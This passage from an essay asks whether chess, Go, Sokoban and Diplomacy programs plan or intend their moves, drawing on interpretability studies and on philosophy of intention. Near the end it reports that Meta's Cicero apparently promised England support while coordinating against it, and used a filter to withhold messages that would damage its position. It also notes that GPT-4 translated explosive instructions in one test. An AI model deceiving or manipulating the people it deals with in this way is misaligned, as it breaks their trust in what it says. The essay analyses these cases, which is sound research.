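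Against other programs, however, the same model had a rating of only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In their tournament, search added several hundred points to the networks that could use it:

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 rounds of search |
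|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By 2026 the networks had improved modestly. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) rated a new Leela network at 2,374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2,466 when it evaluated each legal move. Ruoss's model rates 2,299 on the same scale. The single pass also needed less than a fiftieth of the computation. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained this network further by having it play against itself without search, which raised its rating by about 17 points.

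Miłosz and colleagues call such networks master-level and avoid the word "grandmaster", which others have used freely. Their choice seems right, because the evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from online blitz, where the human opponents also have little time to calculate. Nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

Search still improves play. Versions of Leela that combined the new network with search beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a smaller project, rated one program at 1,658 when it used its policy alone and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

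The networks are weakest where a solution is long. When Miłosz and colleagues gave the new Leela network positions with a forced checkmate, it solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. Part of this decline occurs because the network had to find every move of a solution, so longer solutions gave it more chances to fail. But if the positions that arise during a mate in five are about as hard as other mates in four, and likewise for shorter mates, we can estimate how often it found the *first* move by dividing each figure by the one before. That gives about 94% for mates in three and 75% for mates in five, so the first move seems harder to find when checkmate is further away.

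Solving puzzles also differs from playing well. When the researchers trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, it solved 96.8% of a large test set, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by about 260 points. Finding forced wins is evidently a small part of what makes the original network strong.

### A weakness in Go

A policy learned from experience may fail where experience gives no guidance. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well.

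In Go, a group of stones dies when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the attack and beat top programs without a computer's help. The attacking program also beat other strong programs it had never trained against.

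The likely explanation is that such rings almost never arise when a strong program plays against itself, so training did not teach the network to judge them correctly. A careful amateur would count the empty points. The network's failure is a little like what Bourdieu called hysteresis, where a disposition that suited old conditions persists in new ones.

But KataGo also searches, so its failure doesn't show that it lacks look-ahead. More search made the attack less successful but didn't remove the weakness. The search uses the network to suggest moves and to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play, so when the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search is unlikely to explore moves that would save it. A person who plans ahead but misjudges the danger can fail in the same way.

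In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and others tested three defences against these attacks: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. With extra practice, the programs apparently learned to handle more kinds of ring but still lacked whatever lets an amateur count.

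### A test for plans inside a network

Researchers call a program *model-free* if it learns which actions bring reward without being given, or built around, a model of the game in which to try out moves. A model-free network, or one that picks a move in a single pass, may still be able to look ahead. A network with fifteen layers carries out fifteen stages of computation before it produces a move, and training may have shaped some of those stages to work out consequences.

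A workable test for planning is whether something inside the network represents later moves or positions, and whether the present choice depends on that representation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact version, defining a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model can read those actions from the network's internal state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. The paper reserves "search" for producing several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best.

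Deep Blue and AlphaZero pass the first test because their programmers wrote the tree search into them. To test a network alone, researchers have to examine its *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They train a *probe*, a simple model, to predict some feature from the activations, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. So the researchers also alter the activations, such as by setting one to zero or copying in activations from a different position, and check whether the network's chosen move changes as expected.

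This test is weaker than the earlier definition of a plan, because it doesn't require commitment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied these methods to a Leela network without its search. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both sides' moves. The researchers asked whether the network represents that move while it is still choosing the first.

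They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller one did not, hoping that simple rules of thumb would not be enough to solve these. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for example by adding a piece, which changed the larger network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller one's. They then ran the larger network on the original puzzle and copied in its activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time.

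The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an average effect large enough to cut it from 50% to about 37%.

One component in the network's twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When the researchers set a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, a probability of 50% fell to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

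Another of the experiments suggests that the network does more with h4 than recognise an open line towards the king on the present board. The network has components that follow the moves of particular pieces, such as rooks. When the researchers stopped the rook components from passing on what a rook *on h4* would attack, the right move usually became much less probable, although no rook stood there yet. The same was true for other pieces, and the effect was large in 60% of the puzzles. Using information about what a piece would do after a later move is look-ahead, even if the network learned to do it by recognising patterns.

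So this network passes the test in these positions. They are unusual, however, because Jenner and colleagues selected hard ones that had been solved. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. The experiments also follow only one line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares several. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), identified more components involved in the same network's look-ahead.

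Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of simple features and traced which ones affected a given move. They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two highest-ranked moves in a position. The overlap averaged only 7%, and less than 2% when the network clearly favoured one move. The network seems to process candidate moves in parallel, with few features shared between them. This is a way of comparing moves, but it isn't yet evidence that the network compares whole sequences of moves.

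In one example, White can give checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers suppressed a feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. A feature that had been useful in other positions was apparently interfering with the choice of move in this one.

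### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann and colleagues returned to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and recorded the move it would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 before the first layer to 2,268 after the last, with more than half of the gain in the last three layers. But in thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first and the final layer replaced it.

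The researchers repeated Jenner's experiments on 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles. The network still seemed to look ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and the same internal connection mattered. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that connection reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, though the network would have played a different move either way.

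Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that its last layers favour safety. When they altered the activations so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good causal evidence for a preference for safety, though it doesn't establish exactly how that preference works. The training method does not seem to be the cause, since the search that supplies the training targets gave the right move 93% of its visits in these positions.

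A chess player can calculate a sacrifice to the end, distrust it and castle instead. We would say that she foresaw the line but did not adopt it. Similarly, in the forgotten puzzles the network's representation of later moves still affects the probabilities, but something else decides the move. The working test therefore has to be about the choice itself, because finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict what it will play.

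### Routes for boxes

The best evidence of a learned plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a model-free network on the game. Unlike the chess networks above, it had a memory that carried over between steps. It solved more levels when it was given a few extra steps of computation before its first move. This suggested that it was planning, but extra computation might also help a network that only follows a rule of thumb.

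Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same type of network and used probes to look for its plans. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square. It correctly predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate a different direction, the program pushed the box that way about half the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they required only that at least one of the alternative directions work without obviously ruining the level.

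A second probe predicted the player's own path reasonably well, but changing those activations altered the player's move in only 7% of cases. Reading a feature with a probe therefore doesn't show that the feature has much effect on the player's moves. Thomas Bush and colleagues found similar plans at about the same time and also tested them by intervention on 200 levels they made by hand.

The program sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these walks than at other comparable moments. When they made the program wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The circling seems to be a learned way of gaining time to compute.

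A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), shows where the network stores its plans and, in part, how it builds them. The network has grids with one number for each square of the warehouse, and many of these grids stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. If two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, one grid holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed.

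The network extends a route forwards from each box and backwards from each target, one square at a time. When a route reaches a wall, the network produces negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. Where routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The earlier study found no sign that the network compares complete plans and chooses the best, though the researchers had little confidence in that result. The later study shows that pieces of a plan compete with each other, which may achieve some of what comparing complete plans would.

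When the researchers erased the memory held in the 59 grids that store routes, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%. They redirected a box in 86% of attempts by editing the grids directly. The network had trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the connections that extend a route. They found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they had trained separately. Nobody built these routes into the program, and its next push depends on them, so it passes the test.

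### Language models that write out a plan

Some language models also play chess fairly well just by continuing the written record of the moves. Ruoss and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess. Reasoning in words had been less successful as of April 2026, when *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known case of a language model reaching competition level in chess that way.

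A model that reasons in words can at least write down its plan. He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, trained language models to do this in several two-player games. Before each move, the model writes what the opponent was trying to do, what the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends to do, and how the opponent will reply. Training rewards the model when these statements match what the opponent wrote and did. Performance improved by 22.1% on average.

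The text mentions a later move, but the choice may not depend on it. He and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can lead to different actions, which makes it hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the reasoning or from the move. Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't settle whether the choice depends on them, since a model could predict the reply correctly and still choose on other grounds. Researchers could test this by replacing the predicted reply with a different one and letting the model continue. If it makes the same move whatever the text predicts, the written plan isn't guiding its choice.

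### Keeping to a plan

A program can play well without being committed to any later move, like the Nim player who calculates afresh on every turn. Ruoss and colleagues found that this caused problems when their model was winning easily. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves or in five. It rated both as certain wins, so it did not favor the shorter one, and it had no record of its past moves, so it did not reliably continue the one it had started. The model sometimes switched between winning lines until it drew or even lost. The researchers solved the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%.

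A person with several checkmates available would pick one and finish it. But the model still reached such positions regularly, so judging each position afresh was enough for nearly everything else. This fits Bratman's view that plans help an agent coordinate its actions over time, and it suggests that a very good policy can often do without them.

The version of the chess network that Jenner and colleagues tested has the same limitation. It receives only the current position, so if it later plays the rook move it had foreseen, it must have found that move again. AlphaZero can keep the part of its search tree that follows from the moves played, so earlier calculations affect later choices, but only as evidence. If the search visits another move more often, the program drops the old line, however long it has been following it.

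The Sokoban network comes closest to having a plan in the full sense, because its memory carries a route from one step to the next. When two routes were equally good, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the network follow either one by changing its activations. When they pushed it towards a worse route and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one and followed it. Bratman would expect much the same of a sensible planner. It is less clear whether anything in the network resists reconsidering a route, or whether the route stays in memory only until another overwrites it.

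## When to attribute intentions and agency

Suppose an observer can see from a record of games that a player's moves form a strategy, but doesn't know whether the player was a person or a program. The example of the drilled Nim player shows that she can't conclude from the moves alone that the player intended to carry out the strategy. Yet people infer intentions from conduct every day and are usually right, so the inference must be sound under some conditions. Those conditions ought to be the same for people and programs, because she would learn nothing new from a test that programs fail simply for being programs.

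### Predicting a player by its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. In this method, which he called the *intentional stance*, we work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) contrasts this with the *design stance*, which we take towards a toaster when we predict what it will do from what its makers built it for. Lee Sedol, who lost a Go match to the program AlphaGo in 2016, could not run its network in his head, so he could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do to win.

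Dennett's best-known example is a chess programmer's complaint, reported in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1978), that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program represented a great deal about chess, but no part of it represented the thought that the queen should come out early. The habit resulted from other things the program did. Dennett still thought the description was true, because it captured a real regularity in how the program played.

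Dennett made the same point in a fable, *Two Black Boxes* (1992). Pressing one button on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing the other button always makes a green light flash. Scientists open the boxes and find two different computers, joined by a wire. They can trace every step from a button to a light, but they can't explain why the colours are so regular. The pattern occurs because the first computer sends a sentence it takes to be true when someone presses the first button, and one it takes to be false when someone presses the second. The other computer checks each sentence against its own store of facts. To understand the regularity, the scientists have to describe the messages as true or false, which a list of the electrical steps doesn't do.

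People adopt the stance easily, which makes it less useful as evidence. *Trigens Can't Swim* (Pinchbeck, 2008) describes how players of the video game *Doom* come to think that one monster attacks another out of rage, when it is following a rule to attack whatever has just shot it. Players can also miss a pattern that designers want them to see. In *Halo*, small aliens run away screaming whenever their leader dies, but the designers estimated that fewer than a third of players made the connection.

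Dennett partly answered this by pointing out that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. Saying the monster feels rage doesn't help either, because the rule about attacking predicts its behaviour just as well. AlphaGo is different, since nobody has a simpler rule that predicts its moves.

Under the intentional stance, however, we can perfectly predict all three Nim players (the table-reader, the drilled player and the calculator) by assuming that each wants to win and knows which positions are safe. If being predictable in this way is all there is to having an intention, then all three have the same one.

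### A machine that looks up its answers

Many philosophers think that what happens inside a system also matters. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject. A huge team of programmers has listed every hour-long conversation in which one party's remarks make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

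He compares it with Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. This guarantees him one point from the two games. Anyone who saw only one board would attribute deep plans to him, but Jones intends only to copy moves.

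Block's argument is about intelligence, but it applies to intentions too. If the machine's remarks seem to lead a listener towards some conclusion, it doesn't follow that the machine is trying to lead her there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present Block's case as a decisive objection to judging minds by behaviour alone.

Dennett replied that nobody could build the machine. Block's own rough estimate is 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Anything that can converse for an hour must therefore have a more efficient way of producing its answers, and Dennett thought this was why good conversation is such strong evidence of a mind. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber discusses the argument in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), and has calculated that a memorising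 machine the size of the universe could sustain only a conversation too short to count as a test.

Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is asking what intelligence is, not how we detect it. That seems right, but our observer wants to know what she may infer, so it matters to her which machines could actually exist.

Some games can be played perfectly by looking up each move. A short printed list is enough for Nim, as the table-reader's play shows. Chess programmers have built tables that give the best move in every ending with up to seven pieces, which covers more than 400 trillion positions. In one of these endings the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and every move in the table is correct. A table for the whole of chess isn't feasible, since by one estimate there are nearly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. So we can infer very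 little about how a player works from perfect play in Nim or a simple ending, but much more from perfect play in the middle of a chess game, where fewer methods could produce it.

The endings tables also differ from Block's machine in that no programmer thought of their moves, and grandmasters can't explain some of them. A computer found the moves by working backwards from every possible checkmate. The tables don't look ahead when they play, but their moves are good because the program that built them did the equivalent in advance.

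### What happens when the prize is spoiled

Animal psychologists have a test that goes beyond the pattern of behaviour without examining the brain. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then made some rats ill after eating the first kind and others ill after eating the second. When they gave all the rats the lever again, but no food, the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to work for pressed it less than the others.

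If pressing had still produced pellets in the last stage, the rats could have discovered by trial that the pellets were no longer worth pressing for. Without pellets, they had to combine what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*, and behaviour that changes in this way *goal-directed*. In 1982 Adams found that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses beforehand, but not if they had made 500. After that much practice, the sight of the lever was apparently enough to make them press.

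People can behave like the second group. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they said they disliked it. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they had to use their non-dominant hand. But practice does not reliably produce such habits in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation.

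Chess tournaments provide a natural version of the test. A player half a point behind the leader may have to beat him in the last round, which makes a draw worth no more than a loss. If she then avoids drawn endings she would normally accept, her moves depend on what the result is worth to her as well as on the position.

A program might be unable to make this adjustment. AlphaZero's network gives each position a single value between −1 and +1. A certain draw is worth 0, and so is a position with equal chances of a win and a loss. If draws now count as losses, the first position should be worth −1, while the second is still worth 0. The network gives both positions the same value, so it would have to learn new ones. Later versions of Leela estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, and a program that uses those estimates can recalculate the values immediately.

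Outcome devaluation tests whether a player has an aim that controls what it does, but not whether the player plans, since a rat that stops pressing a lever once the reward loses its value need not have planned its presses.

### Does a gambit player intend to lose a pawn?

We can know that a player aims to win without knowing which of a move's other effects she intends. In a gambit, a chess player offers a pawn to bring her pieces out faster than her opponent. She knows she will probably lose the pawn, but it is still an open question whether she intends to lose it.

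Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. They assume she has beliefs about cause and effect and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a definition meant to cover AI systems as well. An agent intends to cause an outcome by one action if some alternative action would be at least as good were the same outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

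In symbols, suppose the agent chooses *a* and could have chosen *b*. She intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if

E[*U* | *a*] ≤ E[*U* | *b*, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *a*]

and no smaller part of *Y* satisfies the same condition. Here E[*U*] is her expected utility. The second requirement excludes side effects, which could otherwise get into the set along with the outcome she wants.

Suppose the gambit player believes that her chances depend on two things, and that her expected scores are as follows:

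| | Lead in development | No lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn kept | 65% | 50% |
| Pawn lost | 55% | 35% |

The gambit gives her the lead but loses the pawn, and leaves her with a 55% chance of winning. A quiet move does neither and leaves her with a 50% chance. If the quiet move also gave her the lead, her chance with it would be 65% and she would play it instead of the gambit, so she intends to get the lead. If the quiet move lost the pawn without giving her the lead, her chance with it would be only 35% and she would still play the gambit, so she doesn't intend to lose the pawn but accepts the loss to get the lead.

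But this assumes that the gambit move produces the lead and the loss separately. In many gambits, the opponent falls behind because he spends time taking the pawn. If we add the capture to the model as the cause of both, then guaranteeing the capture after the quiet move also guarantees the lead and the loss. The quiet move is then worth 55%, the same as the gambit, and the definition implies that she intends her opponent to take the pawn, but still not that she intends to be a pawn down.

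Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. If the model treats the man's being hit and his death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends only the first. If it treats them as one event, she intends his death. They conclude that intention depends on the choice of model. This dependence fits Anscombe's point that people act intentionally under some descriptions and not others, so it is not necessarily a weakness. The right variables for modeling a player are the ones she herself distinguishes.

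So the definition also implies that the drilled Nim player doesn't intend to leave safe combinations, since they have no place in his model of the game. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

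The definition covers only the intention *with which* someone acts. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from intentions for the future, although they suggest in an appendix that the definition also captures commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy settles its later decisions. Choosing a policy isn't commitment in Bratman's sense, since even a player who calculates afresh on every turn has a policy.

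### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can inspect a program's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when somebody else guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always responds optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

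They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. Programs trained with the coin always at the far end kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of them, so they were not running only to get the coin. Programs trained with coins in many places picked up the nearby coin and no longer headed for the end. Before the researchers moved the coin, both kinds of program would have seemed to be trying to get it.

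Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, the model told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that the model had intended to get him to seek help. In another case, the model translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user mentioned that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A more plausible explanation, which they also consider, is that the model refused because the extra sentence revealed what the instructions were for.

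This is a general problem with the test, because telling a system that an outcome is certain also changes its input in other ways. It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. A network that has stopped learning has a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, so strictly speaking its policy never changes. Ward and colleagues look instead at whether its behaviour changes in the new situation, which makes sense of the CoinRun results. But by that standard a table of chess endings has intentions too. If its moves have been driving the enemy king to the edge of the board and we put the king there ourselves, the table will give a different move.

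Outcome devaluation avoids this problem. When a draw loses its value, every piece is still on the same square, so the table will give the same move as before.

### Agents with plans and agents without

Whether a system intends a particular outcome is a narrower question than whether it is an agent. Some researchers have built plans into their idea of an agent. In the 1980s and 1990s, partly under Bratman's influence, computer scientists developed *belief-desire-intention* programs, which store the three kinds of state separately and keep to an intention once they have adopted it. Bridewell objects that such programs capture only part of what people mean by an intention. For example, people expect someone's plans to affect what she notices, and these frameworks do not guarantee that. Bratman himself treats planning as one kind of agency, typical of adult humans, and allows that simpler creatures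 act purposefully without it.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that a minimal kind of agency does not require plans. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward that follows. Butlin thinks such programs meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, because they interact with their surroundings and learn to do what brings success. He thinks those that also search a model of their surroundings can act for reasons, because they choose each action based on what it would lead to.

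This gives a reasonable account of the difference between AlphaZero with and without its search. It also implies, surprisingly, that how a network learned matters. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network to predict another program's judgements rather than to win games, so on these grounds it would not seem to qualify as even a minimal agent, although it might choose exactly the same moves as a network that had learned by winning and losing.

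Leonard Dung proposes describing a system's agency with a profile instead of looking for a single line between agents and non-agents. The profile covers how far the system pursues goals, acts independently, affects the world directly, plans for the long term and acts for reasons. A fielder ranks high on most of these but needs little long-term planning to catch a ball. A chess engine may calculate twenty moves ahead but affect only a chessboard. The account is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding what follows from the comparison. For example, a profile doesn't settle which features are relevant to whether a program deserves blame.

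In 2025 David Abel and colleagues argued that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference from which we assess it, including where we draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. For instance, Block's machine is certainly an agent if we count its programmers as part of it, but hardly seems to be one if we don't.

Also in 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that we can recover this model from the agent's choices. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of each action doesn't need one. The proof depends on giving the agent many different goals, so it doesn't directly apply to a chess network trained only to win. But it supports giving players new goals to find out how they work.

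### Five players

The following table applies these tests to a fielder under a high ball, a grandmaster playing blitz, a table of chess endings, a network that chooses moves without search, and a program that searches.

| Player | Can we predict it by its aim? | Does it respond if the outcome loses its value? | Does it represent later states? | Is it committed to later moves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
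| Fielder | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Not for this ball |
| Blitz grandmaster | Yes | Probably | Often | Sometimes |
| Endings table | Yes | No | No | No |
| Policy network | Yes | Not usually | In some positions | No |
| Searching program | Yes | Yes, if someone changes the scoring | Yes | No |

The answer in the first column is always yes, so the intentional stance doesn't distinguish between the players.

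Baseball has a good example of devaluation. Suppose the game is tied in the last half-inning, with fewer than two outs and a runner on third base. The batter hits a long foul ball. If the fielder catches it, the runner may then run home and win the game. A sensible fielder lets it drop, although it looks just like the balls she has spent years learning to catch. So she intends her ordinary catches, even if she runs by a rule that never represents where the ball will land.

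The grandmaster can decide to avoid draws, but with only a few seconds for each move she may sometimes follow her habits instead. This is an open question, which one could study by comparing blitz games in which a player needs a win with blitz games in which a draw is enough.

The searching program is almost the reverse of the fielder. It represents thousands of later positions and, if a programmer changes what counts as a good result, it immediately chooses different moves. The program is less independent than the rat, because a programmer changed its aim, whereas the rat changed its own by becoming ill. But in both cases the choice of action depends separately on what the action leads to and how much that is worth. It is fair to say that the program makes a move *in order to* win a rook, but it doesn't follow that it intends to make the next move in the line it has calculated.

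The policy network is the hardest case. In some positions, its choice of move depends on a representation of a later move. Yet it has no setting for what a draw is worth, so it normally can't respond when that value changes. Sandmann and colleagues came close to creating such a setting when they found and weakened a network's preference for safe moves. Their success suggests that something like the value of safety is partly separate from the rest of what the network has learned.

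The endings table passes only the easiest test. It follows a strategy, because its makers built it to succeed, but we have no grounds for saying it intends anything.

### Cicero and its "intents"

Programmers sometimes call part of a program an intention, but the name doesn't establish that the program has one. In *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games*, Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall (2020) modelled a program called S# as it played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. From its moves and messages, they could predict its actions with about 89% accuracy and its "plans" with about 88%. A plan meant a type of strategy, either leading the other player or following. Its "intent" was to maximise either its own payoff or fairness, depending on which of its component strategies was in control, and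 the researchers had assigned those labels themselves. Their success shows that the labels are useful for prediction, which is the standard Dennett would apply.

Whether to attribute intentions matters more in the case of Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in November 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. Cicero played 40 games online against people who didn't know it was a program, and it finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

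Cicero first predicts every player's likely moves and chooses its own. It then gives a language model its *intents*, which are the moves it has chosen and the moves the message should encourage the recipient to make. The language model writes a message that fits them. After further messages, Cicero repeats the calculation, and its intents may change.

Meta's researchers said Cicero was largely honest and never intentionally backstabbed its allies. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend that sea, and once England believed the promise, Cicero reported back to Germany.

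If Cicero had promised England support and only later found a better move, it would have broken its promise without having lied. Cicero doesn't commit itself to its intents, so we should expect broken promises of this kind often. But the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England, so a later change of intent is a less convincing explanation. The intents behind the two messages may still not have matched, or the language model may have written something Cicero's intents didn't support, as it sometimes did. To settle the matter, we would need the intents Cicero held when it wrote to England.

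Even a message that contradicted those intents would be deception in the full sense only if Cicero sent it to mislead England. Ward's definition suggests asking whether Cicero would still have sent it if England had been certain to leave the North Sea undefended. The language model had learned from human players, who often make such promises, so it might have sent the message simply because a person would have.

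There is better evidence that Cicero hid things on purpose. Its designers added a filter that estimated how the other players would respond to a message and blocked messages that would damage Cicero's position, such as one revealing an attack. Cicero therefore withheld these messages because of their estimated effect on other players. In a later study of about two dozen games, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won through its strategy and was poor at deceiving and persuading people.

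### Do learning machines have a habitus?

The Italian sociologist Massimo Airoldi describes programs like these in Bourdieu's terms rather than Dennett's. He developed the idea in his 2021 book *Machine Habitus* and explains it in an interview with Rannisto and Tikka, in *Konehabitus nyt! Bourdieulainen tutkimus algoritmien yhteiskunnassa*. A machine-learning system takes in the traces people leave, such as what they write, buy and listen to. It forms dispositions from them without any awareness, and its outputs then help reproduce the society the traces came from. Airoldi says that machines thus acquire a kind of practical reason. For example, a program can recommend music to experts without any knowledge of music history.

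Parts of Airoldi's comparison fit game-playing programs very well. A policy network trained on human games picks up human habits, including bad ones, without learning any maxims. The comparison also helps with cases where nobody intended the result. If a program recommends mostly male composers because its users have always listened to them, there may be no plan in the program or in the company that runs it.

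But Airoldi is interested in how machines reproduce social patterns, not in how they produce a particular action. He says a simple spam filter and a large language model are not very different for his purposes, but the difference matters here because the language model may represent what its output will lead to. The comparison also fits AlphaZero less well, since it learned entirely from games against itself and so absorbed no human culture of chess beyond the rules. Bourdieu's players also care about the game because they grew up in it and have something to lose. Airoldi has called the culture in a program's code a kind of "pseudo-habitus", which seems the better term.

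### Answering for a pattern nobody intended

Suppose that for ten years a manager has decided whom to promote. He had a reason for each choice and never set out to favour anyone, but nearly all the people he promoted went to the same few schools as he did. This benefits him, because he is now surrounded by allies. Is he responsible for the pattern?

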